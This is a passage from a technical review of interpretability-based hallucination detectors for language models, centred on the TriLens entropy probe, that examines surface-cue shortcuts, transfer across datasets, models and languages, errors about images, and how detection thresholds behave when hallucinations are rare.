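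The JSD did worst on HaluEval. Yang and colleagues attribute this to intermediate layers that have already reached the final prediction, so the JSD is close to zero for both right and wrong answers. Entropy can still differ between answers when this happens. Suppose a layer and the final output both give two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for one answer, and 0.99 and 0.01 for another. The JSD is zero both times, but the entropy is 0.693 nats in the first case and 0.056 in the second.

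A DoLa-style JSD covers everything between a given layer and the end of the network, including later attention blocks, whereas PKS covers a single FFN, so the JSD is not a test of PKS either.

### Supplied answers and surface cues

TriLens collects its readings by teacher forcing. When the answers are supplied to the model, its internal states cannot have caused the errors in them. The same is true when InterpDetect scores answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. However, the TriLens paper's introduction describes the entropies as tracking certainty "during generation".

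Using supplied answers also makes it unclear whether the probe detects falsehood or something else about the text. According to *CHORD* (2026), a paper on another detector, each HaluEval question-answering item contains a passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated answer. *CHORD* has models write their own answers and keeps the supplied hallucinated answer for evaluation. Yang and colleagues instead use the dataset's labels, so their probe learns to tell the supplied right answers from the supplied hallucinated ones. If the two sets differ in length or phrasing, the probe can use that difference.

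The effect could be large. Suppose 80% of the hallucinated answers were full sentences and 90% of the correct ones were bare names or dates. A detector that flagged every full sentence would have an AUROC of 0.85 without any information about the facts.

Differences in style would almost certainly affect the entropies. After "Canberra", a model may predict a full stop, a comma or another word. After "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", it may predict the end of the answer. These predictions can differ in entropy although both answers are correct. The TriLens paper does not specify whether the probe uses the last token of an answer or an average over several tokens. Style would affect an average too, because full sentences contain many easily predicted words that a bare name lacks.

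A result from Gemma-2-9B adds to the concern. The residual entropy after only the second of its 42 layers separates HaluEval's correct answers from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.70. This early in the network, the entropy seems more likely to reflect a difference in wording than a judgement about whether the passage supports the answer.

SQuAD2.0 poses a different problem because its supplied labels mark whether the passage answers the question. If Yang and colleagues used these labels, a probe could succeed by recognising unanswerable questions, regardless of the answer's content. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they mention a fixed preprocessing procedure but do not explain where the wrong answers come from.

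Other researchers have checked for such shortcuts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, used only the length of a Llama model's answers and obtained AUROCs of 0.69 on open questions from Natural Questions, 0.69 on SQuAD and 0.64 on TriviaQA, with a language model judging correctness. An appendix reports similar length patterns in HaluEval. Lee and colleagues also tested length alone and found AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogue portion and 0.511 on FaithDial. Their probes' AUROCs were more than 0.34 higher on each dataset. *HalluSAE* (2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts by using a sample of 1,800 HaluEval answers balanced for length, error type and question difficulty.

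Based on these figures, length alone seems unlikely to explain AUROCs above 0.9, though none of the figures comes from TriLens's own examples. Lee and colleagues' check would also not detect other cues, such as differences in punctuation or in how often an answer repeats words from the question.

Yang and colleagues report no control for length and no text-only classifier. The project page they link for their code does not mention such a control either. Training the same network on the answer's length, punctuation and word overlap with the question would show how much of the result depends on the model's internal states. A more demanding test would use answers each model generated, with right and wrong ones matched for length.

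## Transfer to other datasets, models and kinds of error

Yang and colleagues' main results come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset with the same model. People who use a detector rarely have such a close match. They may apply it to a new dataset, repeat the training on another model, or move the trained detector to another model without retraining. The errors may also be of a different kind, for instance when someone uses a detector trained on short factual answers to check a summary. Success in one of these cases is only weak evidence of success in the others.

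### A trained detector on a new dataset

Yang and colleagues trained a TriLens probe on each of their four datasets and tested it on the other three. They did the same with two earlier detectors. The values are mean AUROCs.

| Detector | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other datasets | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 | 5.9 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 | 8.7 |
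| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 | 10.0 |

In the transfer test, TriLens kept about 86% of its margin above guessing, compared with 73% for the ICR Probe and 64% for SAPLMA, and all 12 of its results were above 0.79. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Yang and colleagues don't make clear how they obtained their baseline results. They also don't name the model in their description of the test. The ICR Probe's mean of 0.825 matches its average for Gemma-2-9B in the main results, but TriLens's mean of 0.907 doesn't match its Gemma average of 0.927.

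Probes trained on SQuAD2.0 transferred best, with a mean of 0.863, and those trained on TriviaQA transferred worst, with a mean of 0.826. If the SQuAD2.0 probes learned to recognise unanswerable questions, they may detect a general uncertainty that also accompanies wrong answers on other datasets. Successful transfer does not rule out reliance on surface cues, because several datasets could share the same difference in wording between right and wrong answers.

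Yang and colleagues also trained one probe per model on all four training sets together. These pooled probes had an average AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.909 for separate probes, and scored 1.0 to 2.1 points lower on every combination of model and dataset. One probe can therefore handle several known tasks with only a small drop in AUROC. This does not test transfer to new data, because the pooled probes had training examples from every dataset.

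The paper presents the transfer results as a diagnostic, not as evidence of universal generalisation. This caution is justified because all four datasets consist of English questions with short answers, and the experiments limit responses to 32 tokens.

*CHORD* includes a harder test, though without any logit-lens detectors. The researchers kept the language model fixed, trained detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh. Four of the seven benchmarks contain questions answered in words, and the others contain school mathematics, short programs and calls to software tools. Four existing trained detectors, including SAPLMA, averaged between 0.637 and 0.680. InterrogateLLM, which needs no training, reached 0.715, so a trained detector can do worse than an untrained method on unfamiliar tasks.

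*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, a master's thesis by Preiß (2025), also found that probes did not generalise across HaluEval, TruthfulQA and ReFact, a benchmark that hides false facts in fairly long texts. Preiß tested 130 variations of a probe that combines several layers, and the best reached an F1 of 0.82 on HaluEval. Training on two benchmarks in succession reduced the drop in performance in some cases, but not consistently.

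### The same method retrained on a new model

Retraining lets a detector adapt to a new model, but the most useful layers may also change. For each model and dataset, Yang and colleagues found the layer where residual-stream entropy alone best separated correct from hallucinated answers. The table counts layers from zero and gives each layer's relative depth in brackets.

| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
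|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 1 (2%) | 10 (32%) | 21 (78%) |
| SQuAD2.0 | 2 (5%) | 11 (35%) | 4 (15%) |
| HotpotQA | 40 (98%) | 31 (100%) | 27 (100%) |
| TriviaQA | 40 (98%) | 31 (100%) | 27 (100%) |

In Gemma-2, the best layer moves from almost the beginning of the network to almost the end when only the dataset changes. The best layer may be only slightly better than its neighbours, so this shift can exaggerate the difference between datasets. Still, no fixed rule such as "read the late layers" holds across the whole table. TriLens avoids choosing a layer by giving the probe all of them, whereas ReDeEP's settings for Llama3-8B ranged from one FFN to 30.

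The best layer for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA and TriviaQA is the last one, where the logit lens returns the model's actual output distribution. The most informative single-layer entropy in these four cases can therefore be computed without the lens. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.834. Length-normalised entropy, another measure of output uncertainty, scored only 0.593 for the same model and dataset in the main results. The gap may arise because the two measures use different tokens, or because the 0.593 comes from a different set of answers.

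Wang's *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* offers a way to choose a layer without labels, although the probe at that layer still needs them. The method estimates the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. For each answer's state, it finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest states of other answers, and calculates μ = r₂/r₁. If the states occupy d dimensions, then

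P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ, for x ≥ 1

The two distances get closer together as the number of dimensions, d, increases. A median ratio of 1.07 means d is about 10, and a median of 1.035 means d is about 20.

This estimate often peaks twice across the layers, once in the middle of the network and again, usually higher, near the end. The paper's hypothesis is that the earlier peak reflects the meaning of the text, while the later one reflects the choice of words for the next token. The selection rule, FEPoID (first effective peak of intrinsic dimension), takes the earliest peak, but skips a peak if the estimate then climbs without a break to a higher value within a set number of layers (seven in the main tests).

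The next table compares FEPoID with two other ways to choose a layer. One takes the layer with the highest dimension, and the other trains a probe at every layer and takes the layer whose probe has the lowest validation loss. The values are mean AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets.

| Task | Model | FEPoID | Highest dimension | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
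| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Questions | Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.846 |
| Summaries | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| Summaries | Mistral-7B | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.712 |

FEPoID is hardly better than validation loss on questions, but it has a clearer advantage on summaries. It is also faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama, while validation loss takes 30.

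These experiments used probes of hidden states, which worked best in the middle layers even on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where TriLens's single-layer entropies worked best at or near the last layer. A probe can learn how any layer represents information, but the logit lens decodes a state well only if it already resembles a final-layer state. FEPoID could therefore choose the wrong layer for a detector based on the logit lens.

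Some of the gap between Llama and Mistral comes from how the models end their answers. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, but Llama often continued to the 30-token limit. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe that reads the last token of such an answer reads a state from after the model has contradicted itself. Every detector in the study improved when it read the end of the first sentence instead, and the gains were larger for Llama. A method can therefore appear to fail on a new model because of which token it reads.

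Preiß tested probes on eight language models. One performed steadily after retraining. Another, which compared layers by cosine similarity, did worse on larger models, but their labels were also less balanced, so size may not be the only cause.

### A trained detector moved to another model

A TriLens probe trained on one model cannot be applied directly to another, because the number of readings per answer depends on the number of layers and the probe has one set of weights for each reading. Cutting longer lists to the 84 readings of Qwen2.5-7B would match up layers at different relative depths. The thirtieth reading comes from the tenth layer in every model, but that layer is 36% of the way through Qwen2.5 and only 24% of the way through Gemma-2.

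One remedy is to align layers by relative depth, stretching or compressing each model's readings to the same number of points, but the peak layers above suggest that this would work better on some datasets than others. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, all three models peak within 2% of the end. On HaluEval, they peak at 2%, 32% and 78% of the depth, so a probe trained on one model would apply its weights to the wrong layers of another. Entropies can also differ in scale between models, because the maximum rises with vocabulary size, from about 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens to 11.8 for 128,000.

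*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses relative depth to compare the circuits behind hallucination in five models with 28 to 48 layers. Attention blocks and FFNs with a stronger effect during hallucination were more common in early layers and at the two ends of the network, while those with a stronger effect during correct answers were more common from the middle onwards. The models matched only roughly. Blocks with a stronger effect during hallucination made up 22% of the relevant blocks in one model and 65% in another, and in LLaVA they extended over the whole network. The models share a tendency, but a classifier with separate weights for each layer would need a much closer match to transfer between them.

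Inputs of equal length do not solve the problem either. TPA adds up its contributions over layers, so it produces 126 numbers for every model, yet a large normalisation contribution to numerals had opposite meanings in the two Llama 2 models. *CHORD* trained SAPLMA and two other probes on each of three models with about 8 billion parameters and hidden states of the same width. The probes worked well on the model that supplied their training data but performed close to chance on the others. Separately trained models do not necessarily store the same information in the same coordinate, so a probe's weight on the 500th number of a Llama hidden state has no particular meaning for a Qwen state.

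*CHORD* tries to learn relations within the states that hold across models:

1. It pads the states of all models to a common width and divides each into blocks.
2. It treats every combination of a selected layer, token and block as a node in a graph.
3. A small attention network compares the nodes by position and similarity, then combines them into one score.
4. During training, it repeatedly holds out one source model and favours updates that also improve detection on that model.

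The main test held out one model family (Llama, Qwen or Ministral) at a time. The method's average AUROC over eight target models and seven benchmarks was 0.804, compared with 0.715 for InterrogateLLM and 0.498 to 0.518 for the ordinary trained detectors. The average fell to 0.708 without the attention network and to 0.727 without the held-out training. The method also worked on larger models than those in the TriLens study, averaging 0.830 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

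The same benchmarks appear in training and testing, so these results do not cover transfer to a new model and a new dataset at once, as the paper notes. A preliminary experiment with simpler graphs reached 0.69 to 0.73, but its printed formulas use the same questions for both models, so a detector could improve its score by recognising questions that most models find hard.

Entropy might transfer better than hidden states because it measures the same property in every model. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, had average detection scores between 0.64 and 0.67 on the eight target models without any training, whereas LapEigvals, a trained detector that summarises attention patterns, did no better than chance. A direct test would be to train TriLens on two models, align the layers by relative depth, and score answers from a third. InterpDetect avoids the problem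 of transfer between models by using a separate reader model, so the detector always receives states from the same model.

### Longer answers, other languages and confident errors

Wang's layer-selection method was worse at detecting errors in summaries than in answers to questions. Its mean AUROC was about 12 points lower for Llama and 8 points lower for Mistral. The summaries could be up to 130 tokens long, more than four times the limit for answers. Longer text allows more opportunities for an isolated mistake, which the model's state at the end may not reflect. But the researchers also labelled summaries with a different tool, so length may not explain the whole difference.

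A detector trained on deliberately altered answers may also fail to recognise errors that models make unprompted. HaluEval's hallucinations were produced deliberately, and models can answer some of its questions from memory. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) collected errors that four models made without being prompted to make them. It used Wikipedia facts newer than the models' training data and withheld the relevant passage in half the cases. An unsupported claim in this dataset therefore cannot come from a memorised copy of the new fact, though it may reflect older knowledge or a plausible guess.

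In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic with six models, using TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation. Their detector uses changes in hidden states and attention between layers, along with output probabilities, but not the logit lens. For every model, the detector performed worse when trained in one language and tested in the other than when trained and tested in the same language. Performance fell less for Phi-4-mini and Aya, which are multilingual, than for the models designed mainly for Arabic. With only 193 test questions, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

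The Arabic token probabilities were lower and more spread out than the English ones, so the researchers normalised each language separately. They replaced each value with its rank within its language, then mapped the ranks to a normal distribution. If the median probability were 0.7 in English and 0.5 in Arabic, both would become zero. This requires answers in the new language, but not their labels. It can also hide a real difference between the languages, since the Arabic probabilities may be lower partly because the model hallucinates more in Arabic.

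Confident errors are especially hard for entropy-based detectors to catch. If a model strongly associates Australia with Sydney, its lens readings may favour "Sydney" as sharply as they would a correct answer, and their entropy would then be low from the middle layers onwards. The hidden-state probes in Wang's *Confidently Wrong* detected some errors that a model repeated in every sample, so internal states can contain information about such mistakes, but entropy may not retain it. Yang and colleagues do not divide their results by the model's confidence, and an average AUROC could be high even if the detector missed most confident errors.

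### Errors about images

Models that process images can hallucinate an object, its colour or its position. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) tested an existing detector on two models, using 250 image-question pairs per category. The detector applies the unembedding matrix to the state of each image patch at every layer and takes the highest probability of the answer's token as evidence that the answer is in the picture.

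The metric is mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over different thresholds. Its chance level depends on how common the class of interest is, so a value of 0.8 can be no better than guessing.

| Kind of question | InternLM-VL: chance | InternLM-VL: logit lens | InternLM-VL: output probability | Qwen2-VL: chance | Qwen2-VL: logit lens | Qwen2-VL: output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
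| Attribute | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Comparison | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Relation | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.755 | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 |
| Counting | 0.856 | 0.898 | 0.946 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 |

The logit lens scored within 0.02 of chance on hallucinations about attributes, comparisons and relations. Phukan and colleagues explain that it can detect something green in a picture but cannot tell whether the green belongs to a person's hair or jacket. They instead measured the similarity between the answer's middle-layer states and those of the image patches, since these states carry more context. For Qwen2-VL, this raised the score to 0.911 on attributes and 0.685 on comparisons. For counting, however, the model's output probabilities worked best.

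This detector looks for the answer in the input, whereas TriLens measures the entropy of readings from the answer itself, so the failure does not directly apply to TriLens. A text detector that relies on similarity to the document could make a comparable mistake. For example, if a report says that one company was founded in 1998 and another in 2003, an answer that gives the wrong company's date still has a match in the text.

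To study what causes hallucination, Liu and colleagues asked a model whether objects absent from a picture were present, added noise to the image information, and then restored one attention block or FFN at a time to its original state. The change in the logits showed how much that block contributed to the answer. Reducing the output of the blocks associated with hallucination lowered the rate of these errors by up to 76%, while accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. This also reduced errors about relations between objects, but not errors about their attributes. Blocks shown to cause hallucination may therefore matter for only some kinds of it.

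The blocks that supported correct answers also tended to support the wrong answer when the model hallucinated. This is partly due to the method, because restoring a block from a run that produced a wrong answer will often push the prediction back towards that answer. Still, a fixed label such as "grounding" can mislead, since the same block can contribute to correct or wrong answers.

### Thresholds when hallucinations are rare

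Hallucination rates vary widely, so a threshold that suits one setting may not suit another. Ridder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B to write better-grounded answers and detect its own hallucinations, and its hallucination rate on their test questions fell from 57% to 13%. The five models Liu and colleagues studied had rates between 12.6% and 15.9% on a deliberately difficult test of image questions. TriLens was trained and tested on data in which exactly 50% of the examples were hallucinations.

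TriLens has an average AUROC of 0.848 on new datasets. For a detector with that AUROC, if the scores for correct and hallucinated answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, raising the threshold has the following effects.

| Correct answers wrongly flagged | Hallucinations caught | Flags that are right if 57% are hallucinated | Flags that are right if 13% are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
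| 20% | 73% | 83% | 35% |
| 5% | 42% | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 97% | 80% |

At the lowest threshold, the detector would produce about 95 correct flags and 174 false alarms in 1,000 answers with a hallucination rate of 13%. A threshold at which four out of five flags are correct would miss 87% of the hallucinations. A lower threshold may suit a system that only sends flagged answers for a second check that uses few resources, while a system that blocks flagged answers may need the highest threshold.

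If a probe's output is a well-calibrated probability on balanced data, users can correct it for a different hallucination rate. They convert the output p to odds and multiply by the odds of hallucination in the new setting, where r is the new rate:

new odds = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r)

An output of 0.80 gives odds of 4. With r = 0.13, the new odds are about 0.60, or a probability of 37%. To be flagged at even odds, a token would need an original output of 0.87. The correction assumes that only the proportion of hallucinations has changed. Ridder and colleagues' fine-tuning also made hallucinated and correct tokens easier to separate in the model's middle layer, so a detector trained on the old states would need new labelled examples as well as a new threshold.

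Accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. Preiß's probes reached up to 96% accuracy when labelling the false parts of ReFact texts, but did not locate those parts precisely. If only 4% of the tokens were false, a program that flagged nothing would reach the same accuracy. Alansari and colleagues used AUROC as their main measure because their models hallucinated in most answers, which raised the area under the precision-recall curve even for weak detectors.
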